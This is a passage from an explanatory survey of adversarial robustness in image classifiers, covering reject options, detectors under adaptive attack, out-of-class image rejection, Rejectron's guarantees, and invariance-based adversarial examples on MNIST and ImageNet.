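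A classifier that may abstain doesn't have to label this empty space. Balcan and colleagues use a rule that finds the training image with the nearest features and returns its label if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise, it abstains. The accepted regions are then small balls around the training images, and an attacker moving in a random direction will almost certainly miss the ones with wrong labels. With 512 features and a ball whose radius is half the distance from its center to the starting point, the chance of hitting it is less than one in 10^150.

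Features from trained networks are less neatly separated. On CIFAR-10, a standard linear classifier on top of the features failed on 100% of images when the attacker could move them either way along a random line. In the best set-up with a reject option, the attacker succeeded on 4.8% of images, and the rule rejected 3.3% of unmodified ones. That result required deleting training images that were too close to another class. Without this step, the attacker succeeded on 33.4%. With features learned without labels, the attacker's success rate could be as low as 1.2%, but the rule then rejected a third of unmodified images.

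These results don't contradict Tramèr's, because his construction would have to search along the attacker's random direction, which the classifier doesn't know. The results also imply little protection against PGD, which optimizes its direction. Balcan and colleagues suggest that their model suits changes in properties such as brightness, contrast or rotation, but Tramèr's analysis is more relevant to attacks with a small pixel budget.

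### The cost in refused photographs

The simplest way to add a reject option is to refuse any image within some distance γ of the classifier's decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi worked out that an attacker must then push an image across the boundary and a further γ beyond it to get a wrong label accepted. If the attacker can move an image by up to eight grey levels and γ is two, any correctly labelled photograph more than six levels from the boundary is safe, but the classifier refuses every unmodified photograph within two levels of it. Raising γ to four protects photographs more than four levels away and refuses those within four.

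Rejection can sometimes block attacks without refusing many unmodified photographs. Suppose every photograph is on the correct side of the boundary and at least six levels from it. With γ at two, the classifier refuses almost no unmodified photographs, and an attacker limited to eight levels can't get a wrong label accepted. Without the reject option, the same attacker could fool the classifier on every photograph between six and eight levels from the boundary.

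*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proved that enlarging the reject region involves a trade-off wherever that region lies, as long as both unmodified and altered images fall in the added part. If the class boundaries stay fixed, the larger region turns some correct labels on unmodified images into refusals, which raises the clean error. It also turns some wrong labels on altered images into refusals, which lowers the error under attack.

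The theorem compares a reject region only with regions that contain it, so a region of a different shape might reduce both errors. Al Makdah and colleagues show in a one-dimensional example that a well-placed region gives a lower error under attack than an arbitrary one with the same clean error. Moving the class boundaries may also help. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network to learn its labels and its reject region together, and report that both errors were lower than with the fixed distance γ.

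### Attackers who want a refusal

All these measures count rejecting an altered image as a success, even if the change is tiny. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejection can cause harm. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to take over. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the car would then succeed without getting the classifier to accept a wrong label.

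CCAT, a training method from 2020, rejects images when the network's confidence is low. On handwritten digits with an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of unmodified images, and its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 (about five grey levels) was enough to cause a rejection, so anyone able to make such changes could make the system almost unusable.

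Chen and colleagues therefore penalize refusals according to the size of the change. In one version, refusing an image carries the same penalty as mislabelling it if the change is below a chosen size, and no penalty if it is larger. In another, the penalty falls gradually from 1 for an unmodified image to 0 for the largest change the attacker is allowed. An attacker can then succeed by causing either a wrong label or a penalized refusal, and the total robust loss is the average, over images, of the larger penalty the attacker can cause in these two ways.

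The paper also proposes a classifier called CPR, a practical version of the distance rule. For each image, CPR runs ten steps of PGD within about 1.4 grey levels and rejects the image if its label changes. To test CPR, the paper introduces attacks that search for wrong labels that survive this check, and others meant to cause rejections by making the network as unsure as possible.

The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 for three classifiers, each with its threshold set to reject about 5% of the unmodified images it would otherwise label correctly. "Free refusals" means only refusing an unmodified image is penalized.

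| Classifier | 8/255, free refusals | 8/255, refusals costly up to 0.4 grey levels | 16/255, free refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES training, rejects at low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| TRADES training with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

CCAT's loss rises to the maximum when refusing an image after a tiny change counts as an error, although a change of 0.4 grey levels is too small for an ordinary image file to record. CPR's loss stays the same, so attackers rarely managed to cause refusals with such small changes unless they could also cause a wrong label.

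CPR's robust accuracy with rejection is about 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255, measured with its designers' own attacks. CPR runs a PGD search internally, which makes its gradients hard to compute. The same difficulty has led to overestimates of other defences' robustness, so a better attack might lower these figures. They are already well below what Tramèr's theorem allows. Combining the best RobustBench classifier with an exhaustive search would give a detector with robust accuracy of up to 73.71% at 16/255, if the classifier's published accuracy is right. But that detector would also reject many more unmodified photographs than CPR does.

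### Detectors under adaptive attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten recent detectors whose designers had assumed that adversarial examples differ inherently from natural images. They found that the supposed differences were not inherent, and that many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

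Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a newer design against attackers who know everything about it. The design leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier then trains on images altered to fool both networks. When the classifier labels an image "cat", the system rejects the image if the verifier's probability for "cat" is below a threshold. The threshold for each label is set to reject about 5% of unmodified images.

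The table shows how often altered images passed the verifier. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains pictures of objects and animals that are larger than the pictures in CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Unmodified images rejected | Successful L∞ attacks accepted (8/255) | Successful L2 attacks accepted (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
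| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The rejection rate in the table's second column is a percentage of unmodified test images. The acceptance rates are percentages of 1,000 altered images that had already made the classifier return a particular wrong label, with 100 for each label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far made these from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. An acceptance rate of 57.2% therefore means that the system accepted 572 of the 1,000 altered images, not that it mislabels 57.2% of all images under attack.

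For CIFAR-10, these results can be roughly converted to robust accuracy. The classifier labels 93% of unmodified images correctly, and the attacks made it output the chosen wrong label at least 96% of the time. If 57.2% of those attacks pass the verifier, robust accuracy with rejection is at most about 42%, even before subtracting the unmodified images that the verifier rejects. Ordinary adversarial training reached 44% at the same perturbation budget in 2018 without rejecting any images, and the best network now reaches almost 74%. Adding this verifier to an undefended classifier therefore seems to protect less than making the classifier itself robust.

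The verifier still did far better than simpler detectors. When attackers targeted detectors based on the classifier's confidence or its internal activity, between 98% and 100% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 got past them. The verifier did better because it was trained on altered images. In a test without this training, the share that got past it rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. This fits Tramèr's result, since the verifier relies on the same technique that makes classifiers robust.

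The difference between the L∞ and L2 results has at least two possible causes. The verifier trained only on L∞ attacks, and training against one norm often protects poorly against another. The L2 budget was also large. On CIFAR-10, an L2 norm of 3.0 allows a typical change of about 14 grey levels per value, compared with at most eight under the L∞ budget. The same L2 budget allows smaller changes per value in larger images, which may explain the better result on STL-10.

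False alarms also matter if attacks are rare. Among 100,000 images of which 100 are successful L∞ attacks, the CIFAR-10 system would catch about 43 attacks and reject about 5,500 unmodified images, so fewer than 1% of the images it rejected would be attacks.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, used no altered images in training. They compared each original image with an altered version, layer by layer, and found that adversarial changes tend to grow sharply at a few layers. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the growth exceeded the normal range at some layer for 88% of adversarial changes but only 4% of harmless ones, such as ordinary image transformations.

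A detector in use doesn't have the original image to compare with. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks on unmodified images to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of a later one. They treat large errors at a few layers as a warning sign, and combine this with a test of how easily slight transformations of the image change its label. They set the threshold using the scores of unmodified images. With 999 such scores and a target of 5% false alarms, for example, the threshold is the 950th lowest.

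This procedure controls false alarms as long as new images resemble the old ones, but it doesn't limit how many attacks get through. Yun and colleagues present the sharp growth as an empirical pattern, not a property every adversarial example must have. An attacker who knows the score can look for changes that fool the classifier while keeping the score low, which is how the simpler detectors failed in the tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Those tests didn't include this detector, so they don't show how well it would do.

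*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests images in batches instead of one at a time. It compares each incoming batch with a stored set of unmodified images, measuring how widely the network's features spread and how they react to random noise. It then mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and repeats the comparison on each split. If the original difference is larger than, say, 95% of the differences from the random splits, it raises an alarm.

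Earlier tests of this kind needed large batches. One detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report that their test detects nearly all adversarial batches of just ten images at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and that it withstands an adaptive attack. This isn't comparable with the verifier's results, because ten altered images together provide much more evidence than one. The test also responds to any change in the incoming images, including harmless changes such as different lighting. An attacker who needs only one altered image to succeed can hide it among ordinary images, and even a correct alarm wouldn't identify which image to reject.

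## Whether a classifier can reject images that show none of its classes

A network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten labels, and none of them fits a teapot, a brick wall or television static. It computes ten scores for such a picture all the same, and returns the label with the highest one. The detectors described so far look for photographs that someone has altered. An out-of-class image may be completely unaltered, and the only right answer to it is ⊥. (Most papers call such images "out-of-distribution".)

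Most networks also convert their scores into confidences. If the scores are f₁ to f_K, the confidence in label k is

e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

The confidences add up to 100%, so the closest a ten-label network can get to "none of these" is 10% for every label. A simple rule is to reject any image whose top confidence is below a threshold. This works if images that show none of the classes get low confidence.

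### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that classifiers often fail to reject images that show none of their classes. For each label, a program kept the image that the network had so far given that label with the most confidence. It repeatedly made random changes to a copy of one of these images, and the copy replaced the kept image for any label where it scored higher. When the program started from static and altered pixels individually, it took fewer than 50 generations to find images for all ten handwritten digits that a network labelled with 99.99% confidence, though they still looked like static to a person.

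The program was less successful against AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of altering single pixels, the network's median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. A second version of the program computed each image from a formula, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. With these images, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of them contained features of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". A few such features are enough to tell a baseball from the other 999 classes, so training did little to make the network detect the rest of the ball.

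Some of the images also fooled other networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting points gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved against one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6%. Averaging the confidences of three different networks didn't stop the program from finding images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the decision boundaries divide the whole input space among the classes. The region labelled "baseball" may be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of baseballs, so an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without resembling a baseball. These figures are mainly of historical interest because AlexNet is long obsolete, but the explanation applies to any network that learns only to separate its classes.

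### Why confidence grows far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the problem is unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, the two-pixel network used earlier to explain certificates has a score of 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂| for "flat", and we can set its score for "edge" to 0. The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.3 for "flat", which gives 57% confidence in that class. If we multiply both pixel values by α, the score becomes 0.5 − 0.2α. At α = 50 it is −9.5, and the confidence in "edge" is about 99.99%.

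The general proof follows the same path. The linear pieces of a ReLU network occupy finitely many convex regions of the space of inputs. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't come back to it, so an input x multiplied by a growing α must eventually stay in one region. There, the score for label k is

α(v_k·x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The label with the largest v_k·x pulls further and further ahead of the others, and its confidence approaches 100%. The only exceptions are directions in which two labels tie for the largest value. These are negligibly rare unless two labels have exactly the same weights in that region.

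Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to lower a network's confidence, but a larger α restores it. Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. In these networks, each score is a weighted sum of terms that fade with distance from the training images. Far from all of these images, every score is close to zero, so each of the K labels gets a confidence of about 1/K.

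But pixel values can't grow without limit. At α = 50, the image (0.6, 0.4) becomes (30, 20), which is far outside the valid pixel range. For valid images, |x₁ − x₂| is at most 1, so the score stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the two-pixel network's confidence in any class never exceeds 62%. The theorem therefore proves nothing about real images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested whether the network is still overconfident on valid images. They multiplied random static by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then lowered every value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, this produces a valid image with about 88% of its values at full brightness. The network classified 99.9% of these images with more than 95% confidence. The test shows that this network is overconfident on meaningless images, though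 another network could in principle avoid this.

### An extra class for everything else

The obvious remedy is to add a label for "none of these" and train the network on examples of it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added 6,000 of their own fooling images as an eleventh class, retrained the network, and ran the program that generates fooling images again. After 15 rounds, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but the program was still finding new images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

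The same remedy worked much better on ImageNet. With 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had partly learned to recognise pictures made from formulas. It also put into the extra class 45 of 70 other formula-made pictures that people had bred to look like real things. The remedy might therefore be less effective against an attacker who made images in a different way.

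Adding a "none of these" class doesn't guarantee that a classifier will reject images outside that class's training examples. The class can fill more than half of the input space, so Dai and Gifford's bound doesn't apply to it, and its label may be stable for almost all images of static. This does little to stop an attacker, who needs only one exception and can search for it. The theorem about scaled inputs also still holds. The winning label may be "none of these" in some directions, but training on a sample of noise doesn't ensure this for every direction.

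### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every label the same confidence on noise, without adding a new label. They made the noise from random pixels and from photographs with shuffled pixels, then blurred it. In a stronger version, they applied adversarial training to the noise, using PGD to find changes that raised the network's confidence within an L∞ limit of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels.

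The table shows how many images a CIFAR-10 network accepts when its confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs. Ideally, all the figures would be zero.

| Images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
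| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered to change the label | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |

Training on noise taught the classifier to reject similar noise, but an attacker could undo almost all of the benefit. Training on altered noise stopped that attack too, without reducing accuracy on clean images. Neither method helped the classifier reject CIFAR-100 photographs or images of classrooms, so low confidence around noise doesn't extend to unfamiliar photographs. The classifier can accept a classroom image even when no attacker has altered it.

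The 0.8% is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, because this training may mask the network's gradient. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) used better adapted attacks to break two published defences against altered out-of-class images.

An attacker can also alter an ordinary photograph of a known class so that a threshold detector wrongly rejects it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that small changes to images from inside or outside the known classes easily fooled the leading detectors of the time. They trained on the worst changes to both kinds of image and reported large improvements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

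### Density models

A classifier learns how likely each label is for a given image, but not how likely the image itself is. A density model estimates how likely the image is, so a system could use one to reject any low-density image, however confident the classifier is. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this in 2014, but the density models of the time couldn't handle images as large as ImageNet's. Better models existed by 2018, but Hein and colleagues cite two studies in which such models gave high densities to images unlike anything they were meant to represent.

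A very crude model shows how this can happen. Suppose it treats the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as independent draws from bell curves centred on mid-grey. The image with the highest density is then plain grey, and its density is about 10^667 times that of a typical image drawn from the model. A rule that rejects low-density images would accept the plain grey image at any threshold that accepts a photograph. Real density models are much less crude, but a high density still doesn't guarantee that an image resembles the training images.

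A density model alone provides no guarantee about a region of the input space. An attacker who knows the model can follow its gradient, as with a classifier, to look for an image with both high density and high confidence for some label.

### Certified low confidence

For an out-of-class image z, a certificate must prove that the network's confidence stays below some limit at every image within ε of z. Layer-by-layer bounds are one way to obtain such a proof. Suppose they show that all ten scores stay between −0.2 and 0.2 throughout this region. The top confidence is greatest if one score is 0.2 and the other nine are −0.2, which gives

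e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 9e^(−0.2)) ≈ 14%.

If the classifier rejects everything below 50%, it rejects every image in the region.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) pursued guarantees of this kind. A year later, Meinke and colleagues wrote that the existing method was hard to train and reduced accuracy, and they built a classifier that combines provable detection with high clean accuracy. A small change to its architecture also provably prevents the growth in confidence far from the data. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Franco, Korth and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify detection within an L2 distance. Their method works with any network and needs no extra training.

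These certificates help against an attacker who starts from a known out-of-class picture, such as a photograph of a classroom, and can alter it only slightly. They offer little assurance against an attacker who can submit any input. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L∞ budget of eight grey levels, the region around one picture contains less than one part in 10^3618 of the input space, so even a billion certificates would leave nearly all of it uncovered. Someone must also decide which pictures should get low confidence, because it would be a mistake to certify low confidence around a picture that shows one of the classes, such as a cat.

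### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that places no limit on the attacker's inputs. The guarantee depends on the flexibility of the learner's rules, measured by their VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" inside some interval of a line and "no" outside it can label two points in all four ways. No interval gives "yes, no, yes" to three points in order, so the VC dimension of these rules is 2.

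The learner gets n labelled training inputs and trains a rule h on them. Then n test inputs arrive from the same source, and an attacker who knows everything, including h, replaces as many of them as he likes with anything he likes. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without their labels and decides which to reject. Let v be the VC dimension and

B = √(2v·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner accepts and mislabels at most a fraction B of the test inputs, and its reject region contains at most a fraction B of the original, untouched inputs. For v = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 1%, B is about 2%. The learner may reject many of the attacker's inputs, as it should. If the attacker replaces 30% of the test inputs, the learner rejects at most 30% + 2% = 32% of them.

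The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for rules that could be right where h is wrong:

1. Find a rule c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction B of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
2. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 1.
3. Stop when no such c exists.

The proof assumes that the true rule is one of those available to the learner. The true rule agrees with h on the training inputs, because h fits them perfectly. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction B of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would qualify as c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training input, and fresh inputs from the same source are similar. It also stops after at most 1/B rounds, so the reject region can't become complicated enough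 to avoid every training input and still contain many fresh ones.

However, the learner must see the test inputs before deciding what to reject. A classifier that fixes its reject region in advance will usually accept at least one input that it mislabels, and an attacker who finds that input can submit it repeatedly. Suppose the learner is looking for an interval of "yes" inputs and every training input is a "no". The true interval may lie in any gap between the training inputs. To be safe without seeing the test inputs, the learner would have to reject every gap, and therefore almost every future input. Once it sees them, it needs to reject only the gaps where they are suspiciously dense.

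This delay is acceptable in some uses. A website could check a whole day's uploads together and block offensive pictures afterwards, but a car has to react to a road sign immediately, without first collecting images of a million others.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one misclassified example and submitted 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most four grey levels. SelectiveNet, a leading classifier with a reject option, mislabelled all of these copies. The simplified method trained a second network to tell test inputs from training inputs, and rejected inputs that clearly belonged to the test set. It could keep both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low. In a second test, the training set had only lower-case letters and half the test inputs were capitals.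 SelectiveNet also did well on this test, with an error rate of 0.81%.

The bound is impractical for photographs. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, and with v at one million, getting B down to 5% would take nearly 30 billion labelled images and as many test images. Rejectron also needs a way to find the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, which nobody has for neural networks. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples here, compared with roughly twice as many in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better for every set of rules. If the best available rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections will both be below 3.5%.

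The guarantee also requires every input to have a true answer. For an image of static, the true answer to "Does this picture show a cat?" is "no", so the theorem covers it. But neither answer to "Is this a cat or a dog?" is true of static, so a correct rule for that question would need a third answer.

Later work has tried to make the approach faster and loosen its requirements. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a series of efficient algorithms that need assumptions only about the training distribution, some of which may reject a whole test set instead of single inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that polynomials closely bound the true rule from above and below. Its algorithm accepts test inputs so that certain averages over them exceed a fixed multiple of the same averages over training inputs by at most a slight amount. A low training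 error therefore carries over to the accepted inputs.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) comes closer to the car's situation, because its learner must respond to each input as it arrives. An adversary inserts inputs among random draws from a fixed source, and abstentions count against the learner only on the random draws. The random draws are important because even intervals are impossible to learn when an adversary controls the whole sequence.

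### Birds against bicycles

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that amounts to a specification for the whole input space. A classifier may answer "bird", "bicycle" or ⊥, and for every possible image:

- if all the human judges agree that it clearly shows a bird, the answer must be "bird" or ⊥;
- if they all agree that it clearly shows a bicycle, the answer must be "bicycle" or ⊥;
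- otherwise, any answer is allowed.

The rules also require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs, so that classifiers can't simply reject everything. Attackers would get each classifier's complete code and could submit any image, including a rotated photograph or a realistic computer rendering. A single confident mistake would count as breaking a classifier, and the first classifier to go 90 days without one would win the main prize.

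None of the impossibility results shows that the contest can't be won. If a picture of a bird is changed in small steps into a picture of a bicycle, the judges stop agreeing somewhere in the middle, and the classifier may change its answer anywhere in that stretch. Dai and Gifford's theorem limits how stable the labels can be, but the contest penalises only wrong labels. A system that gave the judges' answer whenever they were unanimous and returned ⊥ otherwise would satisfy the specification exactly.

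The contest doesn't test whether a classifier can reject images that show neither a bird nor a bicycle, because its rules don't count calling static "bird" as a mistake. A stricter version could require ⊥ whenever all the judges agree that an image shows neither. Every fooling image would then count against the classifier. The stricter rules would still be consistent, since unclear images also lie between clear birds and static, but attackers would have far more images to choose from.

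Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up to the contest with three fixed attacks: small changes to pixel values, rotating and shifting the image, and the Boundary Attack. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index entry for the project's code, lists the scores, which count only the 80% of images each classifier was most confident about. An undefended network trained on ImageNet was right on 92.2% of rotated or shifted images, but on only 1.6% and 4.0% under the other two attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three.

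Brown and colleagues had already shown that a few lines of code that add random noise and mask gradients can completely stop both pixel attacks without solving the underlying problem. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The copy Ecosyste.ms made in July 2024 still carried that notice and listed scores only for the warm-up. The last change to the project's code was in September 2020.

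## Whether a stable label is a correct one

A certificate proves that a classifier's label stays the same for all images near a given one, but not that the label is correct for all of them. If changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a clear 5, a classifier that labels the 3 correctly and keeps that label under any change of up to 20 pixels will mislabel the 5.

Researchers call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's answer stays the same (is invariant) when the right answer changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes these images and ordinary adversarial examples as complementary failures, since the classifier ignores changes that matter for the task in the first case and reacts to changes that don't in the second.

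### Different pictures with identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the size of the change. A network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores has to discard information. Ideally it discards only what is irrelevant to the label, such as the lighting. To see what a network discards, the researchers built one that can also run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, 1,000 of which are scores that alone determine the label. They then combined the scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another, and ran the network backwards to turn the combined list into an image.

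The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. Most of what people would use to recognise the object was therefore in the numbers that the network did not use to classify images. The network's ImageNet error rate of 29.5% was close to that of some well-known designs. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary 152-layer network, though their scores matched only approximately.

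Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the available evidence. The fooling images of 2014 also suggested this, since red stitching on white was enough for a network to predict "baseball".

But if there is no limit on the change, any ordinary mistake counts as this kind of error. Suppose a network labels some unaltered 3 as "8". Changing a correctly labelled 8 into that 3 then leaves the label the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the change to a budget, to test whether robustness within a budget causes such errors.

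### Redrawing digits within a budget

The researchers used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to resemble it. In the L0 version, the program divided the difference between the two digits into groups of pixels and applied only some of them. The successful alterations changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. In the L∞ version, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the full range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced this limit.

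Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Automatic alterations that changed people's label | Alterations by hand that did |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People were almost unanimous about the unaltered digits, so careless labelling doesn't explain these figures.

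Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often networks' predictions matched the new labels. An undefended network's predictions matched on 80% of the successful L0 images, and on 33% and 51% of the successful L∞ images at 0.3 and 0.4. For a network adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the rates were 56%, 0% and 16%. Four other robust networks also did worse than the undefended one on all three sets. The sets are small, because each started with 100 digits and includes only the successful alterations, but the difference is large and consistent.

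Even a certified network failed this test, despite a proof that it keeps the correct label on 87% of test digits under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. A classifier that never changed its label would score about the same, because people changed theirs on 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand. The proof is valid, but 87% is the true robust accuracy only if no change within the budget alters what the digit is.

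A classifier can be very stable on MNIST because most pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). If it first rounds every pixel to the nearer of the two, it undoes any change of less than 0.5 to a black or white pixel. An attacker can still turn a 3 into an 8 by drawing the missing strokes at a brightness of 0.4 and dimming the rest of the digit to 0.6. A person would probably see a grey 8, but the rounding erases the new strokes, so the classifier labels the image "3".

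Training doesn't penalise this behaviour, because the dataset contains only centred, tidy digits and no grey 8s of this kind. The dataset also contains clues that are more stable than the ones people use. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains stable under L∞ changes of 0.4. But writing a digit with a thicker pen also adds bright pixels without making it an 8.

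Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

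### Why no single budget fits every image

For photographs, no single budget covers every harmless change and excludes every change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues show why with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. They replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. A classifier that is stable against every change of norm 19 must label the pineapple "goldfinch". If the budget is smaller, a classifier can satisfy it and still mislabel the noisy goldfinch. The problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because covering up a small object takes only a small change.

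The same argument applies in general. Let D be the distance from a photograph to the nearest image that shows something else. If an image further away than D still shows the original object, no budget is right. A budget of D or more forces the classifier into an error, and a smaller one leaves the more distant image unprotected. Choosing a separate budget for each photograph doesn't help, because the conflict arises around a single photograph.

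To solve this, a better measure of distance would have to place each image closer to every other image of its class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, anyone could classify perfectly by storing one example of each class and giving every new image the label of the nearest example. Finding the right measure is therefore as hard as the classification task.

This is an argument against using a norm to define correctness. It doesn't show that a correct classifier is impossible, since one could label both the pineapple and the noisy goldfinch correctly. Small budgets are also still useful as minimum requirements. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of at most 6.1, far below the 19 needed for the pineapple. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the budget and a change that misleads people is smaller, as Bartoldson and colleagues found when they asked people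 to label attacked images. Some defences had aimed for stability at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, although Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people there. They conclude that training for stability under a norm may be futile against arbitrary adversarial examples. Their MNIST results partly support this even for small budgets, but handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs.

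### Images on which robust networks disagree

Norm-based training also doesn't directly constrain how a classifier labels images far from any photograph. Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet classifiers on such images to see whether their boundaries between classes match people's. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator until two of the classifiers confidently gave the resulting picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Earlier researchers had made robust networks disagree by adjusting pixels directly, which often produced images that people couldn't recognise. Using a generator kept the pictures looking like objects, though some were still ambiguous.

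The study used 1,008 images, covering every pair of the four classifiers and every pairing of eight classes. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image, with no time limit. They chose between the two classifiers' labels and said how confident they were. The table shows how often various predictions matched a participant's choice.

| Prediction | Match with a participant's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images designed using it | 48.6–51.3% |
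| Majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images designed using the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Another participant, on all the images | 81.3% on average |

The first row is not very surprising, because the average over the four classifiers has to be about 50% whatever the participants choose. When two classifiers always give opposite answers and there are only two labels, exactly one of them matches each participant's choice.

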